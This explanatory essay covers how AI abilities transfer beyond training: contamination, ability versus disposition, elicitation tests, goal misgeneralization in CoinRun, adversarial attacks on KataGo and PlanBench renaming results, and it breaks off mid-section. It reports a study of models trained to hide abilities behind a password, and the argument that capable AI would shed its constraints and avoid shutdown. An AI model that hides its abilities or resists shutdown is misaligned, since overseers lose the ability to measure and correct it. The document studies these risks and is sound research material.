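# Whether AI Capabilities Transfer Beyond Training, and Whether Models That Do Not Plan Are Unable or Disinclined To

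## Distribution shift, planning, and the difference between "can" and "does"

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers then usually train it further on example answers and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The finished model answers questions, writes programs and operates other software, on inputs that nobody could have listed in advance. Researchers therefore ask how well an ability learned on one range of inputs works on inputs unlike them. They also ask whether language models, which often do badly on tasks that require looking several steps ahead, cannot plan or can but do not. A bad result does not by itself show which is true.

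Both questions usually start from a failed test, which can have several explanations. A model that gives a wrong route through a maze may be able to solve only mazes like those in its training data, or it may have no method for searching a maze at all. It may also have a method but have given the first plausible-looking route because nothing in the prompt triggered a search. A developer has to train in a missing method, but a better prompt may be enough to bring out an unused one, whether the prompt comes from the developer or from someone who wants to misuse the model.

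### Four kinds of shift

A model's training distribution is the range of inputs it learned from and how often each kind appeared. Classical learning theory covers the case where new inputs come from the same distribution. When they come from a different one, researchers call this distribution shift. They call inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ systematically from the training inputs.

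Distribution shifts come in different kinds. Suppose a developer trains a small network on additions and subtractions of numbers with up to five digits, always in numerals and always one operation at a time. "Forty-one plus six" is a new surface form, because the same problem is written in words. A sum of two ten-digit numbers is a shift in length, and success on problems that need more steps than any in training is called length generalization. "41 + 6 − 12" is a new combination of known parts. A question about how much change a shopper should get is a new domain, because it applies the arithmetic to subject matter that was not in the training data.

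These cases are worth distinguishing because a failure means something different in each. A network that fails on numbers written as words has a skill that depends on notation. One that fails at ten digits may have learned the carrying rule but lose track of which digit it is on. One that cannot work out the shopper's change may not have learned that change is the money left after paying.

A model's score on familiar inputs can reveal little about how it will do on unfamiliar ones, as an experiment in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) shows. The researchers took BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on Amazon reviews 100 times, changing only the random seed. The resulting models told positive from negative reviews about equally well. The researchers then tested them on text from other domains. Scores on narrower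 tests of particular sentiment skills were a strong signal of how well each model would do there, which suggests that models with similar scores on Amazon reviews had learned different things.

The size of a distribution shift matters as well as its kind. For a model trained on five-digit numbers, six digits is a small shift and sixty is a large one. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the Substack writer shash42 argues for dropping the fixed boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and asking instead how far a model extrapolates correctly from what it has seen. Misspelled or newly worded questions were once a fair test of generalization, but shash42 says they are no longer a large shift for current models, which can also handle many combinations of familiar material, notably in coding.

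### Why contamination flatters transfer

The developer of the toy network knows exactly what data it was trained on, but hardly anyone knows this about a model trained on much of the public web. As a result, hardly anyone can say which test questions are new to such a model. Researchers call it contamination when test items end up in the training data. Developers try to remove these items, mostly by searching for matching strings of text, which misses paraphrases.

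In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for what they call semantic duplicates. These are items that are worded differently from a test question but whose solution is enough to solve it. The search covered all of the later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the web-scale text. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No published filtering method they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

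They then measured how such duplicates affect scores. They split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories, into two halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the held-out half. Training on text about similar topics had almost no effect. In a more realistic run, they mixed in four duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate. In all three models they tried, held-out accuracy was 10 to 11 points higher than in a comparison model trained without the duplicates.

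This complicates measuring transfer. The held-out half is a test on new problems in the ordinary sense, since the model never saw those items. But the gain did not carry over to a different set of detective puzzles, where accuracy stayed at about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization.

The evidence for shallow generalization is weaker than the evidence for contamination, though. The researchers concede that a model scoring 28% on the detective puzzles had little chance to show any transfer, since guessing alone scores about 24%. Training on MBPP duplicates did raise accuracy on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%. On a set of logic puzzles, training on the rewritten duplicates barely helped even with the puzzles they copied.

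One reply is that shallow generalization matters little, because a model will still be useful if developers can bring every common task inside the training distribution. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a point about usefulness, but answer that people should then openly acknowledge the overlap between training and test, and that even perfect interpolation between known examples may not be the same as handling new ones. That seems right, since a high score on a contaminated test is good evidence that a model will do well on similar tasks but weak evidence that it will do well on less similar ones.

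### Planning, written and latent

Planning means choosing present steps by representing and comparing their later consequences. The planning horizon is how many steps ahead those consequences reach.

The definition concerns how a system chooses a step, and a system that plans may take the same step as one that doesn't. For example, two delivery robots might both turn left at a junction. One has computed the lengths of two routes to the depot and taken the shorter. The other turns left because left turns at that junction earned reward in training. An observer can't tell them apart by watching them drive, but can by blocking the left-hand road a mile past the junction and telling both robots before they reach it. Only the robot that compares routes will then change its turn.

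A language model's plan can be written or latent. A written plan appears in the output, most often in the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought. A latent plan exists only in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Neither kind of plan reliably indicates the other. A model may write an outline and then act against it, or take a distant consequence into account without mentioning it.

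A network can appear to be planning when it is only predicting the next token, because information it computes for that prediction may also happen to be useful twenty tokens later. The case for latent planning is stronger if the network computes something that makes its next-token prediction slightly worse because it helps with later tokens. Even then, showing planning in the full sense would require evidence that the network compares possible futures.

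### Ability and disposition

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's safety assessment of a coding model, separates capabilities, "the tasks it can complete", from propensities, the behaviours the model may exhibit while completing them. A capability, or ability, is what a model would reliably succeed at if its processing were directed at the task. A propensity, or disposition, is what a model tends to do in given circumstances, whatever else it could do. Researchers define a model's goal-directedness as its actual performance on a given goal as a share of the performance its abilities allow.

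Ability and disposition affect success in differently shaped ways, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put this into a formula. For an ability they use a standard curve from the theory of educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is how much of the ability the model has, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply success turns on the difference. More θ always helps. A disposition can hurt from either side, so the item gets a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

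P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

The factor A scales the curve's peak to 1. The curve is high when the tendency lies between the limits and low outside them. If the upper limit u goes to infinity, so that too much of the tendency does no harm, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model that is biased towards red objects and must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight bias is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, it takes a strong bias. The model may compare the two sums correctly in both cases, so the error is not evidence of poor arithmetic. The researchers tested four such tendencies, including risk aversion and readiness to answer without knowing, in six families of models. Measures of ability and tendency together predicted success better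 than either alone.

Performance probably also rises and then falls as a model's tendency to plan increases, because planning helps it catch problems several steps ahead, but endless deliberation uses up its budget before it acts.

### What "trying" could mean for a network

Jo and Wilson (2025) observe in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference, and that anyone who reads it as evidence of ability already relies on some theory of what ability is. The phrase "would reliably succeed if its processing were directed at the task" relies on a theory from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes their theory as saying that a model can do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Philosophers call this a conditional analysis, and they have applied such analyses to human abilities since Hume.

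In the full version, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions under which, across the relevant questions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X.

"Some set" means a failure on one prompt does not count against the model. "Reliably" rules out luck, since a program that prints random words will eventually produce a correct proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics.

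The clause about explanation stands in for trying, without requiring a will or an intention. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for it. The output should change when, and only when, the input changes in a way that matters to the task. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing the sign with the word "plus" should not. If the prompt had also told the model to answer 57 to everything, the answer would still be correct, but it would stay 57 after the switch to 24, so following the instruction would explain it better than addition does. An output can also pass this test and be wrong, so a model can try and fail.

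A model can succeed at a task without the ability the task is meant to test, either because it has memorized the test or because a shortcut happens to give the right answers. BERT once scored well on judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by checking whether the two shared words, and its accuracy dropped on examples built to defeat that shortcut. A model can also have an ability and fail to show it, which is why cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer a test about another person's false belief in the required format but may still assign the right probabilities to the possible completions. Similarly, training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests probably changes how often it attempts them much more than how well it would do if it tried.

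The analysis also depends on what counts as "the model". Harding and Sharadin count the network's architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They treat everything else as background, including the procedure that cuts text into tokens, the method of sampling an answer, the prompt, the tools and any filter on the output. They admit that this is a convention. Their rule of thumb is that a component that stays fixed in every evaluation may as well belong to the model, and that sufficiently elaborate surrounding software makes a new system with its own abilities. If a chatbot has a perfect output filter, the network can still write forbidden text, but the network and filter together cannot. Similarly, whether a model can finish a long job depends on whether the model includes its harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and limits its turns.

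One objection is that "trying" is too vague to base a definition on. Behaviour can never show which explanation is best, since two different computations may give the same output on every input tested. In some tasks, such as translation, nearly every change to the input matters, so there are no irrelevant details to vary. And someone defending a model can always say that it failed because it was not trying.

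Harding and Sharadin reply that their account does not depend on the word. It requires only that some explanations of an output be better than others, and the better ones are those that more accurately predict what happens when the input changes. When behaviour is not enough to show which explanation is better, researchers have to examine the network's internal computation. To guard against the convenient excuse, Harding and Sharadin would have evaluators set the test for trying in advance, discard the outputs that fail it, and judge reliability on the rest. The verdict is weak if few outputs remain.

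A harder case is a model trained so thoroughly that it never attempts the task under any prompt. It might be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can do the task. One proposed fix, borrowed from the literature on human ability, is to require that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, this means the model has a fair probability of producing that action.

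The reply is convincing for addition, where anyone can list the changes that matter. Planning is a harder case, because habit and foresight usually lead to the same step. The change that matters comes several steps later, as it did for the robots, and many tests of planning don't include such a change.

### Five tests, and how each can mislead

Elicitation means using prompting, sampling, tools or further training to bring out an ability that a model already has. Most of the tests that distinguish a missing ability from a missing disposition use elicitation. The table shows what each account predicts.

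| Test | If the ability is missing | If only the disposition is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Scores stay low under every wording | Some wording, or a worked example, raises them sharply |
| Test the parts alone | At least one part fails | Every part succeeds and the whole still fails |
| Sample many times | Correct answers are no more common than guessing would make them | Correct answers keep turning up in a minority of samples |
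| Fine-tune briefly | Progress is slow and needs many examples | A few examples bring a large jump that carries over to other items |
| Look inside | No sign of the needed computation | The network carries out the computation and the output does not follow from it |

Prompts are the easiest thing to vary, but the results are also the easiest to misread. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a single failure may come from unstable output, an ambiguous question or a fault in the program that reads the answers, so evaluators need many similar items before they diagnose anything. A success can also mislead if the new prompt spells out the method that the model was being tested for. Repeated failure shows only that the prompts tried did not work, and a more skilled user might find one that does. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites this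 dependence on the user's skill as a reason it is so hard to establish that a system lacks an ability.

Planning involves listing the legal moves, predicting what a move leads to, and telling a good position from a bad one. A model that passes a separate test of each skill may still be unable to combine them. Errors also accumulate over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, completes a twenty-step task only 36% of the time, so it can fail often without being disinclined to plan.

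Researchers often report the results of repeated sampling as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. This method has the opposite weakness, since ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 94% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) guards against this with two thresholds. It counts a model as able to solve a problem only if the model's chance of success is above a set level of reliability, and as unable only if that chance is practically nil, which leaves many problems in between.

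Brief fine-tuning has the best theory behind it. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training. They add up the model's prediction error on each of n training examples, measured before it learns from that example, and subtract n times the finished model's average error on new examples. The difference is the amount of generalizable information the model absorbed, in bits. If the ability was already there, a little of this information should improve performance a lot.

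According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits of information from a single example can bring out a large share of a model's best performance when the ability is latent. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, in networks with billions, can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version.

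Researchers sometimes know that a model has an ability because they hid it there themselves. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to reveal an ability only when given a password, then tried to elicit it without the password. Fine-tuning was the most effective method. Putting worked examples in the prompt did reasonably well, and adding vectors to the network's activations did not work. An ability hidden behind a password may be easier or harder to elicit than one that a model merely tends not to use.

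Still, fine-tuning can raise scores quickly for mundane reasons. Donoway and colleagues warn that models learn the expected answer format early, which lifts scores before any ability has changed. Soft contamination is another risk, since 500 rewritten items were enough to raise MuSR scores on questions the model had not seen. Fine-tuning also alters the weights, so on Harding and Sharadin's convention it produces a different model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the original.

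Examining a network's internals avoids that problem but raises others. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact, such as the next three moves, from the network's activations. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers also have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) consider matching internal states to beliefs or intentions too fragile unless the match is grounded in behaviour. Even a positive finding can leave the question of ability open. A network might work out the shortest route but have no connection between that result and its output. On the conditional analysis, it could not give directions unless some prompt or other background condition connected the result to the output.

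## Game-playing agents on unfamiliar levels and positions

Games are useful for studying transfer because an experimenter can change one feature of a level or board position and leave the rest unchanged. Two experiments from the early 2020s found opposite kinds of failure. In a simple platform game, agents still moved skillfully through altered levels but went to the wrong place. In Go, a program stronger than any human lost to opponents that amateurs can beat, because those opponents led it into positions it evaluated incorrectly.

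### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game built to test whether agents trained by reinforcement learning can handle new levels. As *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles between them kill the character on contact. The agent earns reward only for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited and an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them.

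When the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent that learns to fetch the coin and an agent that learns to run right earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them on levels where the coin lay at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent on out-of-distribution inputs but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

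The share of levels in which an agent gets the coin can hide the problem, because the coin often lies in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 altered levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only moved right and jumped at random. The researchers think the difference probably comes from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one of their examples, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin visible behind it.

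An agent that runs right and an agent that seeks the end wall behave alike in these levels too, so Langosco and colleagues built a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The agent has two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood at the wall, and it did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The actor had therefore learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

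Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for telling a wrong goal from plain incompetence. It compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The top line is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal R, averaged over many possible goals, each weighted by its prior plausibility η(R). The bottom line does the same for devices d, fixed rules that turn an observation into a move without any goal. When an agent earns little reward, its goal has misgeneralized if the goal-based explanation fits better, and its skill has failed if the device explanation does. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of goal-directed behaviour above 99.9% for paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start.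 But the researchers had generated those paths from simple rules, and they concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. The diagnosis for CoinRun is based on how the agents behaved.

In CoinRun, goal misgeneralization fell steeply once 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more random placement reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to handle coins placed anywhere.

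In other games, agents needed more varied training to learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then widened the region in which the cheese could appear. The agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training made neither choice correct, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers wanted it to seek lines.

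*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a reason why a little variety in training levels may not help. Standard training maximizes average reward. If the coin lies away from the end in one level out of ten thousand, an agent that ignores it there loses almost no average reward. Its regret on that level, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is still large. The paper shows that training which approximately maximizes average reward can leave an agent with a misgeneralized goal, while training that minimizes the worst expected regret cannot. In grid worlds with randomized levels, standard training again led to goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that minimizes the worst expected regret.

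This newer work repeats the CoinRun result, but still with small agents in artificial worlds. A language model would be harder to test this way because its developer can't list everything that happened to accompany reward during training.

The CoinRun agent could clearly run, jump and dodge. It is less clear whether it could fetch a coin, because the coin had no effect on the critic's estimates. Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence that the agent lacked little of what it needed. Their method derived two candidate goals from unlabelled test levels, and a person picked the one that matched the coin. After 100,000 more time steps of training, compared with the standard agent's 200 million, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Such a quick gain suggests a latent ability, as it does with brief fine-tuning. The evidence is weak, however, because the method is a proprietary product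 of the company that ran the test, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

### A ring of stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a tree search, which uses those estimates to compare possible continuations. So it plans explicitly, whereas the look-ahead researchers later found in a chess network happens in the network's activations. Go programmers measure search in visits per move.

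Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could feed positions to KataGo's network and read its output, but had no access to its weights. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and lose on a technicality of the computer rules. After the researchers patched KataGo to block early passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. They then trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness.

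The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. It lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits and 72% of 50 with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

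The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

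More search helped KataGo, but the gains were small for the amount of search added. The search relies on the network's evaluation of the position where each line of play stops. If the network evaluates a doomed ring of stones as safe, the search corrects the error only when it reaches the capture. Planning further ahead is therefore less useful when the network incorrectly evaluates the kind of position where the search stops.

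KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it started winning again.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on many more such positions. They also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from local patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

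| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 network | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
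| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Freshly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The fresh attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 visits per move. The defended program also beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But the rings that beat it differed from the earlier ones mainly in their size and the stones inside them. To a human player, these differences are slight and make the attack no harder to answer. The network seems to have learned to handle the rings it trained on without learning what makes a ring vulnerable.

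KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network used a local rule to judge whether a group was safe, and that this rule failed for large groups. The transformer also lost, which is evidence against blaming the convolutional architecture. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, because a program whose only opponent reasons exactly as it does may never encounter the trap.

In this case the skill failed while the goal stayed in place. The program is unlikely to have had an ability it wasn't using, because even enormous amounts of search did not remove the weakness, and training on one set of rings transferred poorly to others. More training may still remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust.

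### Whether capabilities or alignment generalize further

Alignment, in this debate, means that a system acts on the goals its designers intended. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment, and that a sufficiently general AI will therefore become dangerous even if it behaved well throughout training. His argument has four main premises:

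1. At some point an AI will generalize so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering, without specific training for its most impressive feats.
2. Good capabilities form an "attractor well". Many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, because a simple logical structure underlies them all.
3. What the system optimizes for is a free parameter. No comparable force pulls its goals towards those its designers prefer.
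4. Becoming more capable gives a system reasons to discard the constraints that training put on it. For almost any goal it might have, for example, avoiding shutdown helps it reach that goal.

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread our ancestors' genes, but the result was hunger and sexual desire, not an explicit wish to spread genes. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms to have sex without it. Critics answer that humanity has hardly abandoned reproduction, since most people still want children and the species is far from extinct.

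CoinRun supports the claim that goals are a free parameter. Reward in training was compatible with at least three goals (reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right), and the agent did not learn the intended one. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that neural network training favours simple solutions, which helps a model keep acting intelligently outside its training data but does much less to keep it acting in line with human values. CoinRun fits this argument too, since running right is probably simpler to learn than finding a small object on the screen.

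The CoinRun result is weaker evidence that capabilities generalize further than goals do. The altered levels came from the same generator as the training levels and had the same kinds of obstacle. The experimenters moved only the coin, which mattered to the goal, and left the features that mattered to the skill unchanged. An equally large change to the obstacles might have broken the skill too. CoinRun also has no bearing on whether a system would discard its constraints, because nothing suggests that the agent could reason about its own training or about being switched off.

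KataGo plays Go far above human level, yet it did not learn to recognize when a ring of stones is in danger, which amateurs pick up easily. This counts against the idea of an attractor well, because if good play had a simple structure that training reliably found, KataGo should have learned this too. Soares could fairly reply that he is describing general intelligence, and that KataGo cannot notice a mistake and rethink its approach as a human player would. Even so, KataGo shows that a system can be extremely skilled on familiar inputs and still have a basic gap.

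One comment under Soares's post questions the timing. Even if doing science and pursuing goals coherently rest on the same underlying structure, one could arrive long before the other. Mass and energy are equivalent, yet humans learned to harness vast amounts of energy without becoming able to make matter in bulk. If superhuman science comes well before coherent goal pursuit, developers may have very capable systems that do not yet resist correction. Results from the two games can't settle the question of timing. Soares says that a better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind.

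Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope defend the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. They observe that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to bring it about. Someone who doesn't know how to engineer a plague can still firmly oppose engineering one. So if developers can give a model human preferences at all, those preferences will cover actions that the model can't yet carry out. A model that is unsure can also ask a person or act cautiously.

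CoinRun partly supports this view. Anyone watching could say that the agent should fetch the coin, and in Armstrong and colleagues' test, a person needed to make only one choice to select the right goal. But the person could choose only because the method had already produced both candidate goals and someone had realized that the difference mattered. In Langosco's original training, no level required the agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

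The Go defences raise a doubt about learning preferences from examples. Humans understood the weakness, and training included many positions that showed the correct judgement, yet the network still misjudged new variations on the same idea. A model could learn human preferences with similar gaps, though the analogy is loose because language models also learn about those preferences from huge amounts of text. KataGo's keeping its goal does not support Millidge and Pope either, because its designers built that goal into its search, which ranks moves by their estimated chance of winning.

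Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, tries to reconcile the two claims by asking how much the AI does without supervision. He says science advances through a loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and build on them. An AI that ran the whole loop by itself would discover options and concepts that nobody had in mind during its training, and so would keep creating its own distribution shift.

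Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary designer who gave early humans their innate drives, tested them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and then left. The drives worked well there. A taste for sweetness led people to fruit, and a love of wide views led them to explore. When she returns, the drives haven't changed, but humans have invented new ways to satisfy them, such as ice cream and video games. Their knowledge held up through the change because failed predictions exposed false theories, but no comparable correction kept their goals in line with hers.

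On this account, Millidge and Pope are right as long as people take part in nearly every turn of the loop, because they can then give feedback on each new option as it appears. Soares's worry applies when the AI runs the loop alone. Byrnes doubts that people will stay involved, is unsure whether an obedient motivation would survive many such rounds, and ends up mostly pessimistic. When he wrote, o1 was OpenAI's newest kind of reasoning model, and he thought that no publicly available model ran the full loop to any significant degree.

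Neither experiment really tests this reconciliation. The CoinRun researchers moved the coin themselves, and the agent did not then invent new options. KataGo comes closer, because self-play is learning without supervision, and the rules of Go determine every result. But self-play did not fix KataGo's weakness with rings before outsiders found a way to exploit it, probably because its games against itself so rarely produced the positions that would have exposed it. Experience corrects a system's false beliefs only in situations the system encounters, so an AI that ran Byrnes's loop alone could carry gaps in its capabilities, as well as in its goals, into situations that nobody had tested.

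## Planning problems with every name replaced

An experimenter can replace every name in a written planning problem without changing the problem itself, which is a more thorough alteration than the CoinRun researchers made to their levels by moving a single coin. If a language model solves the original and fails the renamed copy, it was probably relying on familiar words. Until September 2024, renaming cut language models' scores on the best-known test of this kind to nearly zero. By early 2026, the strongest model in a much harder test solved only about 6% fewer problems after renaming.

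### A truck, a package and a list of rules

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file defines the possible kinds of fact, such as a truck being at a city, and the available actions. The task file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, give the example of a truck that has to deliver a package from Paris to London. The action of driving might look like this:

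```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?truck ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?truck ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?truck ?from)) (at ?truck ?to)))
```

The precondition is what must be true before the action, here that the truck is at the first city and a road leads to the second. The effect is what the action changes, here only the truck's location. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal, in this case loading the package, driving to London and unloading.

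A classical planner is a program that finds plans by search. It checks which actions have their preconditions met, works out which facts would hold after each one, and repeats this from the resulting states until it reaches the goal. Estimates of the remaining distance tell it where to look first. It uses names only to tell whether two facts match, so it does just as well on this version:

```
(:action qz7
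  :parameters (?a ?b ?c)
  :precondition (and (v3k ?a ?b) (m0x ?b ?c))
  :effect (and (not (v3k ?a ?b)) (v3k ?a ?c)))
```

A language model has learned from text about trucks and deliveries, so it can guess from the words alone that loading comes before driving. When the names are replaced, it has to work out the order from each action's preconditions. Renaming changes the surface form of the problem, like writing a sum in words.

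### The claim that language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built the best-known test, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). The group objected that most claims about planning by language models were based on everyday tasks, where a model might be retrieving text from its training data, so they took their problems from planning competitions. In Blocksworld, for example, the model must plan how a hand that can hold one block at a time should rearrange stacks of blocks. The prompt states all the rules, and a program checks the answer.

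The renamed version is called Mystery Blocksworld. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), "pickup" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and a block on the table becomes a "planet". With PDDL-style prompts, GPT-4 solved 106 problems under the original names and 3 under the new ones. The new names are misleading, since "attack" suggests things unrelated to lifting a block. PlanBench therefore also has a version that uses random strings as names.

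By September 2024 the group had tested ten ordinary language models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best model solved 62.6% under the original names and that none reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. The group also tried including the translation back into ordinary names in the prompt. With it, GPT-4 should have solved about a third of the renamed problems, as it did with the originals, but it solved only 10%.

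Kambhampati's group concluded that such models produce plans by "approximate retrieval", piecing together remembered text that resembles the problem. A 2024 position paper from the group claimed that language models can't plan but can help, for instance by proposing plans for a separate program to check. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a model trained to plan tended to ignore the renamed rules and answer with actions from the original Blocksworld, a failure that looks much like retrieval.

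OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the original problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of those with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that renaming lowered the model's score from 94% to 52% in Logistics, a domain about moving packages. Kambhampati's group accepted that o1 seemed to be a different kind of system, trained to reason approximately, but did not think it planned reliably. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger Blocksworld problems, which needed at least 20 steps. A classical planner called Fast Downward solved all 600 of the small problems, whatever names were used, in about a quarter of a second each.

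Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. It recognized 27% of them as impossible and wrote out a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54%. With random names, it recognized 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Showing that no plan exists requires ruling out every route to the goal, rather than finding one that works.

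### 360 new tasks against three planners

In the 2026 revision of their study, Corrêa and colleagues report a much harder test, with 45 new tasks generated in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans take more than 1,000 steps.

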